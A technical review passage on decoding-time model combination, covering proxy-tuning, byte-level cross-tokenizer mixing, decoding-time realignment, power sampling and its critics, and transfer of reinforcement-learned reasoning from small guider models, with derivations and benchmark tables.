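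An independent rerun shows more clearly how much proxy-tuning depends on the expert. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) proxy-tuned Llama-2-13B on five benchmarks, mostly with experts they had tuned for each task. With 7B experts, the larger model added almost nothing: the average score was 44.4, compared with 44.1 for the experts alone and 47.8 for direct tuning. With a 1.1B expert, proxy-tuning substantially lowered the 13B base model's scores on two benchmarks, from 46.1 to 31.5 on TruthfulQA and from 51.3 to 39.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But on TriviaQA, a 1.1B expert that scored only 33.7 alone raised the base model's score from 36.4 to 48.7.

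Fan and colleagues blame the fixed mixing weight. Their method sets a new weight at every token, so that the large model's distribution moves about as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as the small model's did. With the 7B experts, this raised the average score to 46.1. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the adaptive method closed about 90 percent of the gap, compared with 81 percent for ordinary proxy-tuning and 80 percent for the 7B experts alone. Fan and colleagues report 96.4 percent, but that figure is the ratio of the two final scores, 46.1 to 47.8.

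*CPT* (2024) attributes the problem to training instead. The expert learns to predict well by itself but is then used as one term in a sum of three. *CPT* therefore computes the expert's training loss on the output of the whole sum, with the other two models held fixed. This fixes the mismatch but loses the method's main convenience, which is that it works with any small tuned model already on the internet.

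### Code, where the small expert often wins

For programming, Liu and colleagues used a different kind of expert, Code Llama 7B Python, which is Llama-2-7B with further pretraining, first on code in general and then on Python. The two benchmarks were HumanEval (called CodexEval in the paper) and DS-1000, a collection of Python problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts at a problem passes its tests.

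| Test and model size | Base | 7B code expert | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% |
| HumanEval, 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000, 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% |
| DS-1000, 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

Proxy-tuning improved on the large base model every time, but the 7B expert alone did better in three of the four comparisons. Liu and colleagues use the regrouped formula to explain this. They suspect that additional general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialized.

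This may be because the benefits of size and of code training are not additive. Size does help with code, since the directly tuned 70B model scores 20 points above the 7B expert on HumanEval and 14 above it on DS-1000. But a 70B model learns things from a large body of code that a 7B model cannot, so the difference between two 7B models doesn't contain them. Assuming that the two effects add up is less of a problem for chat tuning, where the small model learns most of what there is to learn.

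### Which tokens change

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model with its proxy-tuned version token by token to find out what the chat pair's log-ratio does. The most likely token changed at 13.5 percent of positions on GSM, 17.3 on AlpacaFarm, 18.0 on open-ended TruthfulQA and 24.6 on ToxiGen. Changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens was not enough, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

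They also took the proxy-tuned model's most likely token at each position and measured how much more probability that model assigned it than the plain base model did. In the equations of GSM solutions, the average gain was 0.131 on the left of the equals sign and 0.056 on the right. Writing the left side means deciding what to calculate, which then determines the correct value on the right. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal", typically in phrases such as "is a common myth" or "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues take all this as support for the hypothesis that instruction tuning mostly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge.

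The comparison of the two sides of an equation supports a slightly narrower claim, that the base model needed little help with sums it had already set up. If the base model already gives the correct result a probability of 0.95, steering can add at most 0.05, so a small gain on the right side doesn't show whether a log-ratio could transfer arithmetic skill to a model without it.

The log-ratio is also more than a list of favored phrases. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested such a list by learning one number for every token in the vocabulary and adding the same numbers to the model's logits at every step, regardless of context. This made mathematical delimiters, digits, ways of opening a solution and a marker for stopping more likely, and made restating the question or drifting into a tutorial less likely.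 On MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of an already instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a fixed list can improve formatting and stopping but can't supply the content of the reasoning. Their model had less to gain than an untuned one, so this result isn't directly comparable with proxy-tuning, which raised GSM accuracy at 13B from 6.6 to 26.4 percent. Still, a push toward certain words seems unlikely to produce a gain that large unless it also depended on where in the solution the model was.

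### Recent events and GPT-3.5

When the small model's training adds facts, the log-ratio can carry some of those too. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. Its interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a half-written answer, so they used multiple-choice questions, which need only the probabilities of the letters A to D. The 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023.

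Liu and colleagues made the expert by retrieving ten articles for each question and continuing to pretrain Llama-2-7B on them. Its accuracy rose from 28.4 percent, not far above chance, to 37.2. Adding the difference between the two small models' scores to GPT-3.5's raised GPT-3.5 from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. This gain of about 80 questions is statistically significant, but it is only about a quarter of the 8.8 points that the expert itself gained. The conditions were also generous, since the articles were picked to match the test questions. Liu and colleagues call this an "oracle" expert and note that a realistic one would learn from general web text. Still, both small models were far worse than GPT-3.5 at the task, which shows that a pair can improve a much stronger model if the difference between them shifts scores toward correct answers.

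### Turning the weight up and down

All the results so far used a mixing weight of 1. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on open-ended TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers rose steadily with the weight, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, while more makes it increasingly likely to decline to answer. The change was smooth enough for a user to choose a balance between truthfulness and informativeness by adjusting the weight.

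With a model's own base, a weight of 1 would give back the tuned model exactly. A borrowed log-ratio has no such reference point, so there is no particular reason why 1 should be the best setting, and the best value may differ between tasks. In visual reasoning, *ProxyThinker* (2025) reports improvements over the large model at weights from 0.1 to 1.0, but as the weight approached 1.5 the results drifted toward those of the small expert alone. (In the limit of a very large weight the formula does not reproduce the expert. It picks whichever token has the highest log-ratio, however improbable the expert finds it.)

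### Across tokenizers, one byte at a time

Proxy-tuning requires all three models to share a vocabulary, which mostly confines it to a single family of models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes one byte.

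Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". A model may have some tokens that end there and others that continue past it, as in "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse". The software lists the valid token sequences that spell the existing text, allowing the last token to extend beyond it. The list stays short because the division into tokens is uncertain only near the end of the text. The software then gets each sequence's probability from the model and adds up the probabilities of sequences that share the same next byte. This gives each model a distribution over the same 256 bytes, plus special markers such as the end-of-text marker, so the proxy-tuning sum works as before. Generation is slower because the software repeats this procedure for every byte. The combination is also a slightly different approximation from the original, because rescaling happens at each byte instead of each token.

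Hayase and colleagues used this to apply the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo 2 1B Instruct was the expert and OLMo 2 1B the anti-expert. In the results first published in 2025, the scores were:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
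| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, another set of open-ended requests, Llama went from almost never winning to matching the small expert, and its larger size gave no further improvement. The MMLU gain is large but hard to interpret. The base model scored 27.8 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. That score probably reflects difficulty reasoning through questions and stating answers without examples more than a lack of knowledge.

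The GSM test, in full GSM8K, gives the cleanest evidence. The prompt contained five worked examples that showed the base model how to lay out a solution, and it solved 55.3 percent of the problems without proxy-tuning. Llama-2-70B, which was given no examples, solved 9.6 percent. Proxy-tuning still raised the base model's score by 21 points, to well above the expert's, although the OLMo and Llama models came from different developers and were trained on different data. The table doesn't include a Llama 3.1 8B tuned directly with OLMo's recipe, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the base model and a directly tuned one was closed.

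## Decoding-time realignment and the strength of fine-tuning

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* shows that when the log-ratio comes from a model's own base and tuned versions, multiplying it by a mixing weight λ approximates retraining the model with a KL penalty of strength β/λ instead of β.

Developers don't know the best β in advance, so they usually train several models at different strengths and compare them, which is expensive when the models are large. Decoding-time realignment is meant to avoid these repeated training runs by letting developers train one model and vary λ while it generates text.

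### One tuned model in place of many

The derivation starts from the optimum of the penalized objective. Write q_β for the model that is optimal at penalty strength β:

q_β(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Replacing β with β/λ multiplies the exponent by λ. The model that is optimal at the new strength is therefore

q_{β/λ}(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · [ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]^λ

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to 1. By the first formula, exp(r/β) equals Z(x) · q_β / p. Substituting this brings in a factor Z(x)^λ, which is the same for every answer to the prompt, so rescaling removes it. What remains is

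q_{β/λ}(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · [ q_β(y | x) / p(y | x) ]^λ = p(y | x)^(1−λ) · q_β(y | x)^λ

The reward no longer appears in the equation, so a developer who has both models can compute the right-hand side for any answer without knowing the reward. The developer doesn't need to know β either, because a weight of 2 halves the penalty whatever its original value. The result is a geometric mixture, a weighted geometric average of the two models' probabilities with exponents that add up to 1. Weights between 0 and 1 give distributions between the base and the tuned model. When the weight is above 1, the base's exponent is negative, and the mixture is further from the base than the tuned model is.

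The result assumes that training reached the optimum. Every tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the formula always describes the result of ideal retraining on that reward. But the implicit reward includes training errors as well as what the developers intended, and λ multiplies both. A new training run with a weaker penalty would introduce its own errors instead. If the original training had no KL penalty, β and β/λ are both zero. Changing λ still changes the output, but λ no longer corresponds to any training setting.

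### The rule for each token

Nobody can do the rescaling over all possible answers, so Liu and colleagues apply the same mixture to each next token. With logits, the rule takes one line:

s_λ(t) = (1 − λ) · s_base(t) + λ · s_tuned(t)

Running both models takes about twice the time and memory of ordinary decoding. Averaging the two models' parameters would avoid the extra time and memory, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse.

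In the three-token example, where token A starts another question, B starts an answer and C is a line break, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Weight λ | A | B | C | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 512 |

Each added unit of weight multiplies the odds of B against A by four. Fine-tuning left token C's probability unchanged (its log-ratio is zero), but at a weight of 5 that probability is close to zero because B takes up nearly all of the total. A high weight can therefore suppress tokens that fine-tuning did not discourage.

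### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues used models already tuned on demonstrations as the base, so a weight of 0 gives a model that can already do the task, and the log-ratio covers only the later training on rewards or preferences. This fits the theory, because the KL penalty in that later training measures distance from the same base model. If the base had only been pretrained, a weight of 0.5 would also undo about half of what the demonstrations taught. Tuning on demonstrations used no KL penalty, so the weight could not represent a penalty's strength for that stage.

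Their simplest test rewarded summaries for their length. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small Google model, to summarize news articles, then trained it by reinforcement learning with β at 0.1. A summary scored 0 if it was between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise. They also trained separate models at other values of β. Across the range of weights, decoding-time realignment earned about the same reward as the retrained models and produced similar distributions of lengths. According to PaLM 2, a larger Google model that served as judge, the quality of the summaries fell with both methods as the weight rose, since the reward depended only on length.

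The second test, summarizing Reddit posts, was closer to ordinary practice. The language model was T5-Large, and the reward model was another T5-Large trained on people's choices between summaries. Liu and colleagues again trained at a β of 0.1, then decoded with weights of 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained a new model at each of these penalties. PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts, with each pair in random order to prevent a bias toward the first summary.

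The win rates of the realigned and retrained models stayed close, even at weights above 1. For both, a β of 0.1 was too high, since summaries improved when the penalty was weaker. When the researchers tuned the model by direct preference optimization instead, the sweep suggested that the penalty should be stronger. Developers can therefore use the method to detect a penalty that is too strong or too weak.

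Liu and colleagues also compared the realigned and retrained models on a stricter measure. For pairs of existing summaries that people had compared, they checked how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher average log probability per token. The models' results were close at small weights but diverged as the weight grew. Two models can write summaries that PaLM 2 judges equally good while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text. The win rates are therefore evidence that λ is useful for finding a good penalty, but not that it recreates the retrained model.

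Liu and colleagues also used the method this way on Zephyr 7B, an open chat model tuned at a β of 0.1. They varied the weight from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 score the answers to a set of conversational questions. The released model, at a weight of 1, scored about as well as any setting, but the score was nearly as high at 0.5. When they retrained the model with β at 0.2, it scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the starting model's mathematical ability, which preference tuning had reduced.

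Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report results in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* that allow a less favorable comparison, though they don't make it. They tuned Qwen2.5 7B by direct preference optimization with β at 0.01, then decoded with a weight of 2, which should imitate a β of 0.005. They had also trained the model with β at 0.005 while looking for good training settings.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate |
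|---|---|---|
| Trained at β = 0.01 | 45.5 | 25.2 |
| The same model decoded with λ = 2 | 58.0 | 36.5 |
| Trained at β = 0.005 | 46.7 | 26.9 |

On both benchmarks, which consist of open-ended requests, doubling the weight improved the scores by more than 11 points, while halving the penalty in training improved them by less than two. This is probably because real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so β is only one of several things that determine how far the model moves. The learning rate mattered far more here. With β at 0.005 and a learning rate ten times as high, the Arena-Hard win rate fell to 9.7 percent. The strength β/λ thus describes an ideal training run, and changing β in an actual run may have a quite different effect.

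### Where large weights break down

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of high weights with a task in which a model must turn a list of arguments for and against something into natural prose without adding any of its own. They trained one copy of PaLM 2 to detect added content and used its score as the reward for training another copy, again with β at 0.1.

One list had two arguments about student loans: that it is unfair to deny these borrowers the benefits of bankruptcy, and that canceling the debt would only be a temporary fix for high college costs. At a weight of 0.011, which gives almost the base model, the model added that the debt burdens low-income borrowers most and that forgiving it would be costly. At 2, it presented the two arguments in readable prose and added nothing. At 5, it copied them word for word, with stray numbers and formatting characters between them.

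The answer at a weight of 5 had two faults: copying and stray characters. Copying is a perfect strategy for a reward that only penalizes additions, and a model retrained with a fifth of the penalty might do the same. The stray characters are harder to explain as a pursuit of the reward, since they add content. Zephyr failed similarly at a weight of 10, running words together in the middle of an otherwise sensible refusal.

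A likely cause is that high weights amplify small errors in the probabilities of rare tokens. Suppose both models give a sensible token a probability of 0.9, but the base gives a nonsensical token one in a million and the tuned model gives it one in a hundred thousand. At a weight of 1, the software would almost never choose the nonsensical token. At 5, that token's score before rescaling is 0.000001 × 10^5, or 0.1, so the software would choose it about one time in ten. At 10, it would be more than ten thousand times as likely as the sensible token. Training is unlikely to correct such errors, because the tuned model hardly ever produces these tokens.

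How much weight a model can take may depend on its size. Zhu and colleagues applied a weight of 2 to four models that they had tuned on demonstrations and then on preferences:

| Model | Arena-Hard at λ = 0, 1, 2 | MT-Bench, first turn, at λ = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.8, 15.6, 9.9 | 6.85, 7.49, 7.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0, 11.6, 19.8 | 6.39, 6.98, 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3, 45.5, 58.0 | 7.43, 8.21, 8.59 |
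| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6, 26.2, 36.3 | 6.99, 7.66, 7.74 |

Liu and colleagues tested Zephyr on MT-Bench, a conversational test scored from 1 to 10. The two larger models improved on both tests, the 3B model improved on one and got worse on the other, and the smallest got worse on both. With only four models, this is at most a hint that larger models benefit more, but the pattern would make sense if smaller models' log-ratios contained more error. Auditors can also use weights above 1 to try to make a tuned model's rare behaviors easier to see.

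### Mixing tokens and mixing whole answers

The theorem is about whole answers, and the logit rule only approximates it except at weights of 0 and 1. To see what the approximation misses, suppose every answer has two tokens, an opening (A or B) and an ending (X or Y). The base model gives all four answers the same probability. The tuned model differs only after A, where it gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y a probability of 0.1.

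| Answer | Base | Tuned | Exact mixture, λ = 2 | Token-level mixing, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AY | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BX | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| BY | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Starts with A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

At the first token, both models give A and B equal probability, so the log-ratio is zero and doubling it has no effect. Token-level mixing therefore starts with A half the time. The exact mixture is computed over complete answers. Tuning multiplied the probability of AX by 1.8 and that of AY by 0.2, so at a weight of 2 their values before normalization are 0.25 × 1.8² = 0.81 and 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The answers that start with B keep 0.25 each, so those that start with A have 0.82 out of a total of 1.32, or 62 percent.

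The implicit reward explains why 62 percent is right. In units of β, AX has a reward of 0.59, AY has −1.61 and the other two answers have 0. At the original penalty, the gain from finishing with X after A is exactly cancelled by the occasional Y and the penalty for moving away from the base, so opening with A is worth no more than opening with B. At half the penalty, a model can finish with X almost every time with little penalty, and A becomes the better opening. A model retrained to the optimum would therefore start with A more often. Token-level mixing doesn't account for this because the tuned model's score for A reflects what A was worth under the old penalty. The V terms in the formula for a single token's log-ratio represent this worth, which is the expected future reward minus the penalty. They change when the penalty changes, and multiplying the old ones by λ doesn't give the new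 ones.

The gap between the two methods widens as the weight increases. At a weight of 5, the exact mixture starts with A 90 percent of the time, while token-level mixing still does so 50 percent of the time. Once the first token is chosen, the two methods give the same probabilities for the second, because no tokens follow it. In long answers, almost every token is followed by others, which token-level mixing does not take into account.

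This could explain why the realigned and retrained models on the Reddit task diverged at high weights, but so could imperfect training, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. Their length experiment is somewhat reassuring, because a summary's length depends on all of its tokens, and token-level mixing still produced about the right distribution of lengths.

### Power sampling and its critics

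The base model in the two-token example is uniform, so it cancels out of the mixture. At a weight of 2, exact mixing then squares the tuned model's probabilities for whole answers and rescales them. Token-level mixing squares and rescales the probabilities at each token, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/2. (The software divides all logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so low temperatures favor likely tokens.) The difference between exact and token-level mixing therefore generalizes a problem that researchers have studied closely since 2025 with a single model.

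In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a base model could get from better sampling alone. They proposed sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α greater than 1 and then rescales once. They also proved that this differs from sampling each token at a temperature of 1/α. To weigh a possible next token, the power distribution raises the probability of each complete answer that could follow to the power α and then adds the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities before raising the total to α. The power distribution therefore favors tokens that lead to a few very likely answers over tokens that lead to many less likely ones. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers in which one opening token leads only to uncertain continuations.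 With α at 2, the power distribution picks that token 21 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for sampling at a temperature of 1/2.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same distribution only when the product of the per-token rescaling factors is the same for every answer. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a second paper with that main title) that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token answers.

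Sampling from the power distribution is hard because the rescaling again requires a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du use a standard statistical technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with a chance that depends on the model's probabilities for the two versions, each raised to the power α. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

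With α at 4, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6 to 74.8 percent. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5 percent. On the programming problems of HumanEval, power sampling scored 57.3 percent, compared with 53.7 for the model trained on mathematics. Simply lowering the temperature, an existing method, achieved about three quarters of power sampling's gain on each benchmark, reaching 69.0 percent on MATH500 and 51.2 on HumanEval.

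Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the power distribution is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective whose reward is β(α − 1) times the base model's log probability. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model in this way, the log-ratio would be a multiple of the base model's log probability, plus a constant. It would make the base model's likely answers more likely, and there would be no separate preference to detach.

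However, Talwar and colleagues doubt that the samplers reach the power distribution. They find that as α increases, the Metropolis–Hastings method becomes a plain search for more likely text, which accepts almost any improvement and then gets stuck. They also examined *Power-SMC* (2026), which uses sequential Monte Carlo. It writes many candidate answers in parallel, weights each one to correct for the rescaling at each token, and occasionally copies the candidates with high weights and drops the others. In a run with 64 candidates, the weights became so unequal within 64 tokens that only about eight candidates still counted, and the final answers had only six different beginnings.

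To see whether the correction mattered, they compared *Power-SMC* with a cruder method that writes 16 candidates and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most likely. They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, which allowed them to measure how closely they approached it. The accuracies on MATH500, with α at 4, were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | *Power-SMC* | Keeping the likeliest | Fine-tuned to match |
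|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini Instruct | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

The crude method did about as well as *Power-SMC*, which suggests that the gains come from picking likely text rather than from sampling the right distribution. Matching the distribution more closely helped one model, made a second do worse than it did with the samplers, and made a third give answers too short to be useful. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter answers tend to be more likely, and a distribution that strongly favors likely answers also favors short ones. The samplers avoided this problem because they didn't come close to matching their target distribution.

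Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic about the approach. They argue that rewriting from a random position mostly changes details, since a long solution contains only a few real decisions, such as whether to attempt a proof by induction or by contradiction. Their sampler more often rewrites from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen. In most settings, it used the same number of tokens as drawing many answers and keeping the best, and did better. This result shows that a better search helps, but higher accuracy isn't evidence that the sampler has reached the power distribution, so it doesn't answer Talwar and colleagues' objection.

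The same corrections would work for a mixture of a base and a tuned model. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the technique to combinations of several models, defined over complete texts. In the two-token example, token-level mixing would generate the candidates, and those starting with A would get a weight of 1.64 and the others 1. Copying candidates in proportion to these weights would restore the 62 percent. Experience with power sampling gives some reason for caution, though. The exact mixture is closer to the result of ideal retraining, which at a high weight fully exploits any flaws in the reward.

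### Images, adapters and single preferences

Later work has applied the mixing weight to other kinds of models and other pairs of distributions. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) extend it to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and the geometric mixture of two such distributions has a simple formula. They trained the image model SDXL at six penalty strengths and used each version to imitate those with stronger penalties. The average error on an automatic score of image quality was 0.0004, while the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0014. Weights above 1 eventually made the images worse, as with text.

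Zhu and colleagues avoid running two complete models by training one additional layer at the bottom of the network. They run the text through the network with and without this layer and mix the two sets of logits. They trained the layer on short solutions, so the mixing weight controls how long a reasoning model works on a problem. Negative weights, which steer the model away from short solutions, made the 7B model reason longer and raised its average accuracy on three mathematics tests by nearly 4 percent. In a separate experiment, they trained a 1.5B model to imitate a mixture with a weight of 10. It used half as many tokens as the original and was slightly more accurate on MATH500, so a high weight need not ruin performance when a model learns from the mixture instead of sampling from it directly.

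*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only one model. It compares the model's log probabilities for an answer with and without a user's preference, such as a dislike of games, in the prompt. It treats the difference as the part of the reward that concerns the preference, and the rest as the part that concerns the question. The default weight on the preference part is 20, far above the weight at which Liu and colleagues' text became incoherent. The weighted score can't introduce stray characters here, though, because it only ranks answers or passages that the model has already written normally. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score for following stated preferences from 67.0 to 74.1. Results still declined when the weight was too large, because the chosen answers then fitted the preference but answered the question less well.

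## Carrying reinforcement-learned reasoning to a larger model

The log-ratios described so far mostly carried a way of answering, such as a format, a tone or a readiness to decline. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. Such a model may write thousands of tokens about one problem, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. The training usually involves reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and it takes a lot of compute for a large model, which has to write a great many long solutions. Up-scaling from a small reasoning model and its base would avoid training the large model this way, but it is less obvious that this should work for reasoning than for chat tuning. Making a few words more likely can turn an answer into a polite refusal, but correcting a mistake helps only if the rest of the solution builds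 on the correction.

### ThinkLogit

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* and named the method ThinkLogit. It uses the proxy-tuning formula, with a small reasoning model (the "guider") as the expert and the guider's own base as the anti-expert. The mixing weight is normally 1. The large model was Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model that gives short solutions. The guider was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is 21 times smaller. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on about 800,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained with reinforcement learning, so the guider learned its reasoning from demonstrations rather than directly from reinforcement learning.

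Zhang and colleagues also trained a second guider on preferences over both models' answers. Each pair contained a correct answer from one model and an incorrect answer from the other, with the correct one preferred. The large model supplied the correct answer in some pairs and the guider did in others. They wanted to correct the large model's mistakes without spoiling what it already got right. They used direct preference optimization on 10,000 such pairs, all from mathematics problems.

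Each model answered every question eight times, within a limit of 8,192 tokens. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Guider, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | Guided 32B | Guided 32B, preference-trained guider | 32B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
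| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |
| Mean | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 |

The combination beat both the large model and the guider on all six benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it beat the guider by only one correct answer in 240 attempts, but on the other five benchmarks it led the better of the two models by about five to eight points. Its mean score was 21.5 percent higher than the large model's with the original guider and 24.2 percent higher with the preference-trained one. The last column shows R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek tuned on the same kind of solutions as the guider. ThinkLogit closed 30 percent of the large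 model's gap to it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues gave these two gains as 26 and 29 percent, because they averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and had not yet tested science or code. That version also describes a warm-up in which the large model wrote its first 100 tokens without guidance, because guidance from the start tended to produce repetition. On AMC, leaving out the warm-up lowered the score from 62.2 to 50.9 percent, below the large model's unguided score of 57.2. The later version doesn't mention a warm-up, but it reports the same AIME and AMC scores, so they probably come from the same runs.

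The weight mattered even more. On AMC the guided model scored 36.6 percent at a weight of 0.5 and 41.9 percent at 1.5, both far worse than with no guidance. The drop at 0.5 is odd, since the full change helped. Perhaps half the change is enough to start the large model on a long solution but not to help it complete one successfully, as solutions at that weight were almost three times as long as the unguided ones. A weight of 1 did well on every benchmark, which is convenient in practice, but varying the weight did not give the smooth trade-offs seen in chat models.

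ThinkLogit also works across model families. Zhang and colleagues matched each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, then used the Qwen guider on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B. Accuracy on MATH500 rose for all three, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, for EXAONE.

For reinforcement learning proper, the evidence is thinner. One guider, One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B, came from reinforcement learning on one or two problems (the two versions of the paper differ on the number). According to the earlier version, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's mean score by 13 percent. Almost two thirds of that gain came from a set of hard MATH problems, where accuracy went from 50.8 to 61.1 percent, and AMC didn't improve at all. The later version reports only the AIME results for this guider:

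| Guider and large model | Guider, AIME 2024 / 2025 | Large model | Guided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B, Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 / 7.1 | 14.6 / 8.3 | 17.5 / 11.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.0 / 23.8 | 45.8 / 35.0 | 47.5 / 37.9 |

The second large model could already reason at length, and the log-ratio covers only the reinforcement learning that followed. All four scores went up, although each guider was weaker than the model it guided. But the gains were four to seven more correct answers out of 240, on tests of 30 problems each, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

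### RAST and model size

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, used the same formula with pairs that differ only by reinforcement learning. (The name stands for "reasoning activation via small-model transfer".) Their models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes, with no demonstrations in between. Because the project had also trained the larger models, Ouyang and colleagues could compare each combination with the real thing. What they call the recovery rate is the gap closed. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it was:

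| Large base model | 1.5B pair | 7B pair | 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45% | | |
| 14B | 37% | 84% | |
| 32B | 27% | 63% | 85% |

One of the published recovery rates for the 1.5B pair is 84.1 percent, but the accuracies beside it give 32.5 percent. The 27 percent in the table uses the corrected figure. The 1.5B pair was also at a disadvantage because some of these tests used a different prompt from the one its trained model had learned with.

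By the same formula, the trained 14B model alone closes 65 percent of the 32B gap and the trained 7B model alone closes 30 percent, so combining added about 20 points with the 14B pair and about 33 with the 7B pair. With either pair, the combination beat both the large base model and the small trained model on every benchmark, a better record than proxy-tuning had with code.

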